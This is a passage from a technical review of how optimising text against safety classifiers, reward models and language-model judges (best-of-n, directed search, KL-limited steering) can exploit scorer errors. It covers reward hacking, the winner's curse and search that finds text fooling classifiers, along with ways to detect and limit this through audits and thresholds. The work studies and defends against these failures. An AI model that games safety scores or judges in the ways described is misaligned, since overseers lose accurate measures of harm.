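| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Two other reward models also produced a rise and fall on GSM8K. These declines happened within about 5.2 nats, so damage can appear at sample sizes developers might use. The collapse on BigBench-Hard is far too large to be noise, since at *n* = 512 the reward model selected a wrong answer almost every time.

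OASST was not built to check reasoning, which probably makes the decline worse. Similarly, researchers use classifiers trained on online comments to choose among a language model's continuations, which those classifiers were not built to do.

### Language models as judges

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt on a scale of 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt.

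The overall figure is higher because some prompts lead to poor answers from every model, and the judge gives those answers low scores. This doesn't help best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt. Choosing the response the judge scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random choice. That response was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

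Ties caused much of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt equal scores in roughly two thirds of comparisons. In a separate test with pairs of responses, asking GPT-5 directly which was better raised the share of the improvement captured from 21% to 61%.

Landesberg took the reference scores from an existing dataset instead of collecting new human ratings, and did not test stronger optimisation. The study shows that the scorer is weak, but not whether stronger optimisation would make it worse. It also reveals a gap in the evidence for safety classifiers, because the 88% agreement between Perspective and people was measured on unrelated documents. Agreement on continuations of a single prompt could be considerably lower.

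### Human checks of safety judges

To test whether safety judges follow the same curve, researchers would need human labels for a model's answers before and after optimising them for the judge's score. Recent studies measure agreement at only one point, mostly on text not optimised for that score.

Automated judges can agree closely with people on ordinary answers. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between its judge and one person who labelled 185 answers for unsafe compliance without seeing the judge's verdicts. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of steering for reasoning models, language-model judges and three human annotators rated 80 samples, and kappa between judges and people was 0.74 for final answers. On the original five-point scale, the judges matched people slightly more often (86.7%) than people matched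 one another (84.3%).

*SARSteer* (2025), which aims to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, is more relevant to this question because its human check covered outputs produced under different defences, including steering. Annotators labelled 500 outputs without knowing which defence had produced them or what the judge had decided.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
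| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge's agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.81. It missed only 1.6% of the outputs that people called unsafe, but it flagged 13.7% of the safe ones, apparently because they mentioned a harmful topic. *SARSteer* concludes that the judge overstates the risk and that the defence works at least as well as the scores suggest. This is reasonable because the steering did not use the judge's scores, but it might not hold for a method that searched for low scores.

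The differences between these kappas don't measure the effect of steering, because the studies used different judges, raters, texts and sampling methods.

Some guard models miss many more unsafe responses, which gives a search more errors to exploit. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested several on 35,508 Chinese-language responses to reworded safety questions. A model helped produce the reference labels, and three experts audited samples of them. Llama Guard 4 caught 43% of the unsafe responses and NeMo Guard caught 26%. Llama Guard 4's accuracy of 82% is little better than labelling every response safe, because its reported error rates imply that about 80% of the responses were safe.

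A panel of language models can't easily replace human raters either. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three models to judge about 280,000 responses from safety-patched models, and all three agreed on only about 22% of them. The benchmarks covered general knowledge as well as safety, so the agreement rate for safety judgements alone could differ.

Two recent designs keep the optimised scorer separate from the evaluator. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a vision-language model on a safety task and used a much larger model as a judge only at evaluation time. One of its measures covers the answers that received a higher training reward than before training, and counts how many of them the judge considers reward hacking, meaning that they exploit the reward instead of doing the task well. This is close to the comparison needed for safety classifiers, but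 it uses a model as the reference instead of human judgement.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) optimises prompts against a GPT-5-mini judge. Two people each supplied 120 labels to check the separate judges that detect hacking. Checking the GPT-5-mini judge against human labels in the same way, at several strengths of optimisation, would supply the missing data on how its agreement with people changes as optimisation increases.

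### What carries over to safety scores

The general warning also applies to safety classifiers, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning can exploit the errors of any scorer. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves apply less well, because in their formulas the gold reward can fall without limit as optimisation continues, whereas the share of harmful text can't go above 100%. Harm may also level off without rising again if optimisation has already made the text nearly harmless, even as the text becomes repetitive or useless.

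The reward-model findings also concern different errors from the false alarms that Welbl and colleagues found. The reward-model experiments measure the quality of the texts that the optimiser chose, so the equivalent measure for a safety classifier is the number of low-scoring texts that are harmful.

The harm rate can turn upwards under best-of-n only if the very lowest-scoring texts are harmful more often than texts with slightly higher scores. This invented example has that property:

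| Toxicity score | Share of the model's texts | Harmful share within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 25% | 2% |
| Below 0.01 | 5% | 6% |

A single draw is harmful 39% of the time. Best-of-4 reduces this to 8.6% and best-of-12 to 4.1%. With very large *n*, nearly every returned text comes from the lowest band, so the harmful share rises to 6%.

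Stopping at a threshold avoids the rise. If the software keeps drawing texts until one scores below 0.1 and returns that text, 2.7% of its output is harmful, a lower share than best-of-n achieves at any *n*. The stopping rules of TIDE and TSA should therefore protect them somewhat from the declines in the reward-model experiments, though their steps can still change which texts the model tends to write.

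Bounded scores also make it harder to tell how strong the optimisation is. Gao and colleagues could compare methods by how far the proxy's score had risen, but a toxicity score that has reached 0.01 can barely fall further, even if the search continues to change the text.

A reversal from such a low level would be easy to miss. Researchers would need about 1,000 human-rated texts at each strength of optimisation to distinguish a 4.1% rate of harmful text from a 6% rate with reasonable confidence. That is more than three times as many as Welbl and colleagues had for each setting.

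## Why does agreement fall as optimisation gets stronger?

Agreement between a safety classifier and human raters can fall for at least four reasons. Steering changes the mix of texts, so a larger share of the classifier's flags can be false alarms. Choosing the best-scoring text favours texts that the classifier rates as safer than they are. Optimised text may also be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and a search that learns from earlier scores can move towards texts that the classifier scores wrongly. The change in mix can lower agreement even while the text gets safer for readers, but the other three can leave text that is less safe than its score suggests.

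### Changed proportions

Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, and people would call 100 of them toxic. A classifier flags 80 of the toxic texts and 45 of the harmless ones, so 64% of its flags are right. After detoxification, the model writes another 1,000 texts, and the classifier flags 4 toxic ones and 10 harmless ones. Only 29% of its flags are now right, although it would give any particular text the same score as before.

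The share of flagged texts that people also judged toxic fell because detoxification removed more of the toxic text than of the harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags. Correct flags fell by 95% and false alarms by 78%. If the classifier still catches 80% of toxic texts, only 5 toxic texts remain in the second set. Agreement across all texts would then rise from 93.5% to 98.9%, even though agreement on flagged texts falls.

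Changed proportions are the most likely explanation for the false alarms that Welbl and colleagues found among high-scoring detoxified texts, because the same raters judged that average toxicity had fallen. A classifier that had become generally unreliable would not produce both results. But changed proportions can't explain the summarisation experiments, because people there judged the text itself to be worse.

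If a developer deletes the 125 flagged texts from the first set, 20 of the remaining 875 texts (2.3%) are toxic, but the classifier reports none. Every remaining error is a miss. The classifier's yes-or-no decisions can't help find these misses because they are the same for every remaining text. The outputs that Welbl and colleagues studied did not have to pass Perspective, so false alarms could accumulate among the high scores. TIDE searches until its output passes, so it is closer to the deletion case.

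### Selection on error

When several bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them, the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated its value the most. Economists call this the winner's curse. Best-of-n has the same problem. If all the candidate texts are equally safe, their scores differ only because of the classifier's errors, and best-of-n selects the text whose score errs furthest towards safe. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an extreme case in which one of ten bidders has a perfect estimate. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

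Candidate texts usually differ in safety as well. Suppose each score is the text's true safety plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Higher scores mean safer text. Let λ be the share of the variance in scores that comes from true safety, σ the standard deviation of the scores, and *m*ₙ the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The score of the returned text is then expected to exceed the average by σ*m*ₙ. Of this, λσ*m*ₙ is a real gain in safety and (1 − λ)σ*m*ₙ is an overestimate.

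The table shows the case where true safety and error each have a variance of 1, so that λ is one half.

| Samples (*n*) | Rise in score | True gain | True gain with a perfect scorer | Correlation of score and true safety among returned texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.39 |

Only half of the rise in score is real, but the text keeps getting safer. Gao and colleagues also conclude, from a similar model, that true quality would always rise with the proxy score if independent, well-behaved noise were the only problem. The winner's curse can therefore explain why their proxy scores overstated the gain, but not why the gold reward eventually fell.

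The last column shows a second effect, a drop in correlation from 0.71 to 0.39 even though the scorer's errors are no larger than before. The returned texts all have high scores, so the scores vary less, while the uncertainty about true safety at any given score stays the same. A researcher who compared correlations before and after steering could easily mistake the drop for a failure of the classifier.

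Scoring each text several times would not remove the winner's curse, because a frozen classifier gives the same text the same score every time. The relevant error is the whole gap between that score and people's judgement, not just random variation between scorings.

Requiring a candidate to score above a threshold also favours errors that raise the score, even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a system that keeps a change to itself only if the change measures as an improvement. Suppose a change makes the system worse by an amount *e*, and the measurement has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation *e*. Among changes of this kind that pass, the error averages 1.53*e*, so on average they appear to improve the system by about half of *e*.

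TIDE stops at the first text that passes Perspective, so it favours texts that Perspective wrongly passes. This could explain why its lead over RAD on GPT-2 shrank when Detoxify scored the outputs, though other explanations are possible.

### One peak or several?

To explain why true quality can fall, Khalaf and colleagues proved a theorem about how it changes with the strength of optimisation. Let θ be the strength, such as the number of samples, and let *p*_θ(*x*) be the distribution of the returned text's score *x*. The theorem has three conditions:

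1. Stronger optimisation shifts weight towards higher scores. Formally, for θ₁ < θ₂ and *x*₁ < *x*₂, *p*_θ₁(*x*₁)*p*_θ₂(*x*₂) > *p*_θ₁(*x*₂)*p*_θ₂(*x*₁).
2. The derivative of log *p*_θ(*x*) with respect to θ is continuous in *x* and strictly increases with *x*.
3. The true reward at each score is bounded and never negative.

The theorem states that the average true reward then has at most one turning point, which leaves four regimes:

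- Monotonic improvement: the true reward keeps rising.
- Reward hacking: it rises and then falls.
- Reward grokking: it falls and then rises.
- Immediate decline: it falls from the start.

Best-of-n meets the first two conditions. The percentile *u* of the returned text's score has the density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ given earlier. The derivative of the log density with respect to *n* is 1/*n* + ln *u*, which increases with *u*.

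The third condition is too weak, though. Suppose the true value is 1 for percentiles between 0.5 and 0.9 and above 0.99, and 0 everywhere else. The average true value under best-of-n is then

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

It rises from 0.41 at *n* = 1 to 0.63 at *n* = 3, falls to 0.29 at *n* = 25, and then rises towards 1, so it has two turning points. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with θ.

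In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a version that holds for best-of-n. The average true value of the selected text has no more turning points as *n* grows than true value has as the score rises. If higher-scoring texts are always at least as good, extra samples never lower the average. If true value rises with the score and then falls, the average has at most one peak as *n* grows.

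### A small fault at the top

Suppose a classifier ranks 95% of a model's texts perfectly, but the top 5% by score are worthless. True value equals *u* up to 0.95 and is zero above it. The average true value under best-of-n is

∫₀^0.95 *u* × *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u* = *n*/(*n* + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

| Samples (*n*) | Average score percentile | Average true value | Chance of returning a worthless text |
|---|---|---|---|
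| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 64% |

The true value peaks at four samples, while the score keeps rising. From 14 samples onwards, the result is worse than a single random draw. Score percentile and true value correlate at 0.73 across all the model's texts. That is higher than the 0.65 that Gehman and colleagues found between Perspective and human raters on GPT-2's output, so a respectable correlation doesn't rule out an early peak.

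Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test with 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. The true reward rose and then fell as *n* grew.

Best-of-*n* is so sensitive to faults at the top of the classifier's scale because it mostly returns texts that score there. With 64 samples, nearly half of the returned texts come from the top 1% by score. A fault in that range barely changes an average over all texts. A fault confined to the top 0.1% has little effect on best-of-*n* until *n* approaches 1,000. A developer who has tested a classifier with up to 100 samples per prompt therefore knows very little about how it would perform with 10,000.

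Such faults may be uncommon at the sample sizes people use. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses to each prompt. Accuracy rarely declined, and only in code generation. The tasks had checkable answers, so the result may not apply to safety, but it is evidence that a decline is not inevitable at moderate *n*.

### When harmful texts have the more variable scores

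Agreement can also fall when the scorer has no sharp fault, if its errors are larger on bad texts than on good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The same reasoning applies to harmless and harmful texts.

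Suppose that harmless texts have safety scores with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and harmful texts have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂, with both groups normally distributed. With few samples the means matter most, so the harmless texts win if μ₁ is larger. The highest score in a group of *n* texts grows roughly as σ√(2 log *n*), so with many samples the group with the larger standard deviation wins. If harmful texts score lower on average but vary more, safety first improves and then gets worse. The two maxima are level at about

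*n** = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2(σ₂ − σ₁)² ).

If the means are one point apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, *n** is about 7. If the means are two points apart, it is about 3,000. Yano and colleagues describe this as a rough scale, not the exact location of the peak, but the safe range depends heavily on quantities that developers rarely measure.

Gui and colleagues prove that if the scorer's errors are normally distributed but largest on the worst texts, best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations, true quality declined even though the scorer's rank accuracy was 0.83.

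Harmful texts could plausibly have more variable scores than harmless ones. A classifier that relies on offensive words would score an openly abusive text as very unsafe and a politely worded threat as quite safe, while ordinary harmless texts might all score about the same. The human studies had too few texts with the very safest scores to show whether real safety classifiers have this pattern there.

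A second scorer can make the problem worse. Wachi and colleagues analysed a pipeline where a guard model discards unsafe answers and a reward model ranks the rest. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, pass the guard and get a higher reward than any safe answer. The pipeline then returns a harmful answer 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500. This can happen even if both models have tiny average errors. In experiments with language models, most of the increase in harmful outputs came from harmful answers outranking safe ones, not just from harmful answers appearing among the samples.

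### Why a limit on KL divergence may not help

Developers often penalise or cap the KL divergence from the original model, hoping that the scorer stays accurate on text the model would normally write. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the size of the error grows.

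Under a normal distribution, an error of 11 standard deviations is about 36,000 times rarer than one of 10. Under a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, an error of 11 units is only about 1.4 times rarer than one of 10. With such errors, an extremely high score is almost no evidence that the text is good, because a mediocre text would get the same score with a slightly larger error.

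The KL divergence can stay small even as the average score rises. Suppose, for example, that a text's score exceeds *t* with probability *t*⁻³, so that one text in a billion scores above 1,000. If a steered model returned such texts 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before, its average score would rise by more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead returned texts scoring above a million once in every 100,000 outputs, the average score would rise just as much, but the divergence would be only about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all of the output would be unchanged, and the rest would score highly because of errors. If scores were normally distributed, returning texts 1,000 standard deviations above the mean 1% of the time would give a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

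Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty lets quality grow without limit. This can fail when the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only texts of middling quality have noisy scores. Strong selection then returns middling texts, because only they can get extreme scores.

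When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores looked roughly normal in most of the tests. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it. Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed a decline with OpenAI's reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are related, though they also consider it possible that those models had heavier tails.

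A toxicity score is bounded between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues list a bounded reward as one way to prevent the catastrophic case. But the bound doesn't protect best-of-n, which depends only on the ranking of texts. If a developer compresses a heavy-tailed score to between 0 and 1 without changing the order, best-of-n returns the same texts.

A KL limit can also be too loose when the scorer's errors are ordinary. Always returning texts from a group that makes up 5% of the model's output requires a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. In the earlier example with the faulty top 5%, a method could therefore return nothing but worthless text and stay within a limit of 3 nats. The limit helps only if it is tight relative to how rare the scorer's errors are.

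### Text unlike the training data

A classifier could make errors at the top of its scale because it has seen few texts like the ones that end up there. Welbl and colleagues point out that Perspective was trained on online comments, so a language model's output is outside its training domain. That mismatch exists before any steering, so it can lower agreement from the start. It explains growing disagreement only if steering moves the text further from the training data.

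Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason that gold reward fell in their experiments. They give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better. The model learns to reward length, so strong optimisation produces answers far longer than any it was trained on, and the extra words no longer help. Gold reward fell less with larger reward models, which Gao and colleagues took as a sign that larger models are more robust to unfamiliar text. That is plausible, but they did not measure how unfamiliar the text was.

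High accuracy on past data does little to ensure that a model is accurate at the optimum it predicts. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts the outcome of a treatment from its strength. The data are unlimited, so there is no sampling noise, and the model's average error can be very small. Yet the treatment with the best predicted outcome achieves nothing, because its strength lies in the narrow range where the model is wrong.

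The most direct experimental evidence comes from Gui and colleagues, who gave a reward model called Tulu the same answers to mathematics problems in different formats. When the input included both question and answer, accuracy peaked at 64 samples, with no statistically clear decline afterwards. When the input was the answer alone, accuracy peaked at 4 samples and had dropped by 6 percentage points at 256.

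The decline seems to have come more from the unfamiliar format than from the missing information. When the researchers masked the question but kept its place in the input, the decline almost disappeared, although Tulu still couldn't read the question. This result is from one reward model on one benchmark, and removing the question caused no clear decline on an easier set of problems.

The evidence for toxicity classifiers is more circumstantial. Heavily steered text can be repetitive or break off early, and few online comments look like that. But a person would usually call such text harmless too, so it may be lower in quality without causing much disagreement about safety. A more worrying possibility is fluent text that expresses hostility in ways that were rare in the training comments.

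### Search that finds the classifier's mistakes

Best-of-n finds a classifier error only if the model happens to write a text that triggers it. A directed search uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, so it can reach errors that the model's text would almost never trigger by chance. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) kept neural toxicity classifiers out of their search objective because their optimiser found text that fooled the classifier without showing the intended behaviour.

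Searches over ordinary wording can also raise scores without improving performance on the task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which software revised a prompt to raise its scores from a language-model judge. By copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, one revision raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. The system reused the revised prompt, so the effect carried over to later inputs, whereas a bad best-of-n choice affects only one output.

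It is unclear how far this applies to TIDE and TSA, because repeated tries may explain most of their success. If so, the winner's curse better describes their errors. That description would fit less well for a method that closely followed the classifier's gradient.

### Sampling and directed search compared

Whether directed search exploits a classifier more than sampling does depends on whether the two are compared at equal KL divergence from the original model or at equal numbers of queries. Suppose that one text in a million from the original model is harmful but gets a perfect safety score. Always returning such texts gives a KL divergence of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, whichever method found them. Sampling would need about a million draws to find one. A directed search might need only a few hundred queries if the scores improve along the way, or it might never find one if the scores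 don't help guide it.

At equal KL divergence, best-of-n sampling can raise the average score much more than searching directly for high-scoring text. Kwa and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to find token sequences that a reward model scored highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary output. But the original model was so unlikely to write it that returning it 1% of the time produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Best-of-n could use about 1.7 million samples for the same KL divergence, and Kwa and colleagues note that selecting high-scoring outputs would raise the average far more.

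This doesn't make directed search safe at equal KL divergence. The search found a very unlikely string, and most of its KL divergence came from the string being unlikely rather than from it being wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the true reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL divergence. Wahi reaches a similar conclusion by comparing weight training, selection among samples and prompt search. A method that moves further from the original model may meet larger scoring errors, but it may also move in a direction where the scorer is accurate, so we can't rank the methods by risk using distance alone.

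Another option is to compare methods at equal proxy scores. When Gao and colleagues did this, reinforcement learning at first produced less gold reward than best-of-n but later reached a higher peak, so the more intensive method was not always worse. This result may not apply to searches over a prompt, because reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters.

Nobody knows whether TIDE or best-of-n, given the same number of queries to a safety classifier, would return more text that scores as safe but that people find harmful. Theoretical results for best-of-n don't settle this, because they assume independent samples from one fixed distribution. TIDE doesn't meet that assumption, since each of its steps depends on earlier scores. Wachi and colleagues explicitly exclude beam search, tree search and other stepwise methods from their results.

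## How can the divergence be detected and limited?

The most direct way to check a classifier is to have people rate the optimised text. Human ratings are expensive, so developers also need cheaper warning signs and ways to limit the search. Researchers have tested most of the proposed remedies against larger models or answer keys, and few against human ratings of safety.

### An audit with human raters

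After steering, nearly every text scores low, so 300 random texts might include only a handful that the classifier flags, too few to estimate the rate of false alarms. With stratified sampling, the auditor sorts the texts into bands by score and draws a set number at random from each band, so that the rare high-scoring texts make up a larger share of the sample than of the output. The auditor then weights each rating by the inverse of the text's chance of selection.

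Suppose a steered model has written 10,000 texts, and raters judge 300 of them:

| Score | Texts | Rated | Judged toxic | Weight | Estimated toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 9,800 | 200 | 2 | 49 | 98 |
| 0.5 or above | 200 | 100 | 20 | 2 | 40 |

The estimated toxic share is 138 in 10,000, or 1.4%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 22 in 300, or 7.3%. The classifier matches human judgement on about 97% of all texts, but 80% of its flags are false alarms and it misses 71% of the toxic texts. An audit should therefore report false alarms and missed toxic texts separately.

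*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this kind of sampling for audits of online platforms. It points out that a poor classifier can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because a person judges every sampled text. The method therefore still works even if optimisation has made the scores meaningless.

The best way to divide the ratings between score bands depends on whether false alarms or misses matter more. In the example, two toxic texts among 200 are consistent with a rate from 0.1% to 3.6%, so the classifier could have missed between 12 and 350 texts. Taking about 277 of the 300 texts from the lower band would give the most precise estimate of the overall toxic share. Welbl and colleagues took 30% of their texts from those scoring above 0.5, a share they capped to protect the raters' well-being, and split the rest evenly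 between two lower bands. This design suits a study of false alarms, but it puts only 105 ratings in the lowest band, where most of the missed toxic texts would be after a search for low scores.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared ways of dividing human ratings among score bands, using existing judgements of chatbot answers and of whether cited evidence supports an answer. They recommend starting by sampling each band in proportion to its size. Uneven sampling sometimes did better, but it could increase the error when human judgements varied among texts with confident scores. Optimised text could easily have this problem, since the classifier is confident that nearly all of it is safe. An auditor looking for unsafe text the classifier missed should probably use most of the ratings on low-scoring text, split into finer bands such as below 0.01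 and 0.01 to 0.1.

The audit also needs several strengths of optimisation, such as best-of-n with 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples, to show whether either error changes. The prompts and the pool of raters should stay the same across strengths. Raters should see the texts in mixed order, as in Welbl and colleagues' study. Raters in that study had no clear instruction for text that was only partly comprehensible. Strong optimisation can produce a lot of such text, so the instructions should cover it and ask about quality separately.

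### How many texts to rate

If a share *p* of a model's texts is toxic, a random sample of *n* texts contains no toxic ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if raters find nothing toxic in a random sample of 300 texts, the 95% upper bound on the toxic share is about 1%. To support a claim that the share is at most 0.3%, they would need to find nothing toxic in about 1,000.

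Even 1,000 texts may not be enough. If the true rate were 0.1%, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one toxic text, and a single one raises the upper bound on the rate to about 0.47%. With stratified sampling, the calculation applies within each band, so finding no toxic text among 105 from the lowest band would only show that the rate there is probably below 2.9%.

TIDE's toxic rate of 0.3% on GPT-2 is a percentage of prompts, each with three continuations. Checking it with human raters would require at least 1,000 prompts, or 3,000 texts. With three raters per text, that is 9,000 judgements, about ten times as many as Welbl and colleagues collected per setting. Treating the 3,000 texts as independent would overstate the precision of the result, because continuations of the same prompt tend to be similar, especially at low temperature.

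### A held-out classifier

A second classifier that plays no part in the search can score every text with little computation. If the first classifier's score keeps improving while the second's levels off or gets worse, the search is probably exploiting errors that only the first classifier makes. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the scores still match human judgement, because both classifiers may make the same mistakes.

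Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the effect of shared pretraining on reward models. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, that differed only in their random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, which gave 25 reward models with almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. When one of these models picked the best of *n* samples, models from the same pretraining run rated its picks higher than models from other runs did. The gap persisted in larger models.

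Shared fine-tuning data also inflated one judge's scores. The researchers used reinforcement learning to optimise a language model against the reward models, then graded the results with two judges: a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences, and PaLM 2, which was not. PaLM 2's grades showed more cases where stronger optimisation made the text worse. Both judges were models, and the tasks were summarisation and helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is for safety scores, but it suggests caution about checks like the use of Detoxify on TIDE's output.

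A held-out classifier should differ from the one used for optimisation in its pretraining, its labels and preferably its definition of harm. It also stops being independent once a developer uses it to choose between methods or settings, because choosing by its scores optimises against it too. It is useful for finding texts on which the two classifiers disagree, which can then form a separate group in the human audit.

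### Stopping at a threshold

When texts are drawn independently and the first one that passes is accepted, allowing more draws doesn't make the accepted texts' scores more extreme. It only reduces the number of prompts for which nothing passes.

Welbl and colleagues' test-time filter comes closest to a test, with human ratings of safety, of stopping the search once a text passes. The ratings show that filtering reduced toxicity, but the researchers did not compare the filter with one that kept searching after a text had passed, so it is unclear whether stopping early helped. Saglam and Kalogerias give preventing over-optimisation as a reason for TIDE's threshold of 0.5, but they tested TIDE only with classifiers.

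Stopping at the threshold does not exclude harmful text that already passes it. A stricter threshold may exclude more of this text, but it also requires more samples and pushes the output towards more extreme scores, where the classifier may be less reliable.

### Limits on distance

TIDE's cosine limit applies to the prompt's embeddings, so it doesn't directly restrict the output, which can change completely after a small change in the input. The evidence that stricter limits lead to more toxic text comes from Perspective scores, not human ratings.

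A penalty on KL divergence limits how far the output moves from the original model's, but it can also reduce the improvement in quality. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a language model against a single reward model whose training labels were 25% wrong, and used a larger reward model to judge quality. They could prevent the decline in quality with a KL penalty alone, but this required a weight of 0.2 and removed a substantial part of the improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues note that such a penalty doesn't correct the scorer's errors, and that developers want the output to move away from the original model where the improvement is real.

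If a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence can also stay small while the steered model returns a few extreme mistakes. A measure based on the chi-squared divergence reacts more strongly to these. For an original distribution *p* and a steered one *q*, let

*C* = Σ *q*(*y*)² / *p*(*y*).

*C* is 1 when steering hasn't changed the model's output distribution. Suppose the original model returns a particular text one time in a million, and the steered model returns it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but *C* is about 101.

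*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) builds a sampling method on this measure. If *s*(*y*) is the score, with higher meaning better, the method aims for

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × max(0, (*s*(*y*) − *c*)/β),

where β sets the strength of the limit and *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight of a text grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds *c*, whereas with a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

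Wachi and colleagues prove what such a limit can guarantee when a guard model has already removed the texts it considers unsafe. Let κ be the harmful share of the texts that pass the guard, and measure *C* relative to those texts. However the software then chooses among them, the harmful share of its output is at most

κ + √( (*C* − 1) κ (1 − κ) ).

If κ is 1%, the bound is 4.1% at *C* = 1.1 and 10.9% at *C* = 2, and even at *C* = 1 the original 1% remains. The bound doesn't depend on the number of samples, so drawing more cannot make harm almost certain, whereas with best-of-n it can. This is a theorem, not a test on text that people have rated, and using it requires an estimate of κ from an audit.

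The chi-squared method's practical drawback is that it is conservative. Yu and colleagues write that its performance kept improving with more samples but it struggled to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen *n*.

### Softer selection and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-n picks among the samples at random, favouring high scores, so it returns the top-scoring text less often than ordinary best-of-n. The scorer in the earlier example ranks 95% of texts perfectly but gives its highest scores to the 5% that are worthless. With 50 samples from that example, ordinary best-of-n achieves an average true value of 0.07. Applying soft best-of-n to the score percentiles, with λ at about 4.5, raises this to 0.59. Ordinary best-of-n with just 4 samples reaches 0.62, so soft selection is most useful when a developer has already decided to draw many samples.

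Tests on robots gave a less favourable result. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used soft best-of-n at four temperatures to choose among 75 candidate actions. No temperature was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scorer error, and the paper calls the method "a modest mitigation". It measured the outcomes of robot episodes, so its results are weak evidence of how people would rate text.

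Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune to choose the strength of optimisation from data. It works as follows:

1. Collect a set of texts with both the classifier's score and a trusted true score.
2. Replace each classifier score with its percentile *u* among the original model's texts.
3. Find the strength at which a further increase would stop raising the average true score.

For best-of-n, with *r*(*u*) the true score at percentile *u*, the last step means solving

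∫₀¹ *r*(*u*) (1 + *n* ln *u*) *u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u* = 0.

For the scorer whose top 5% is worthless, the solution is *n* = 3.94, which rounds to the correct peak of 4. For soft best-of-n, the equivalent condition is that true score and percentile are uncorrelated among the returned texts.

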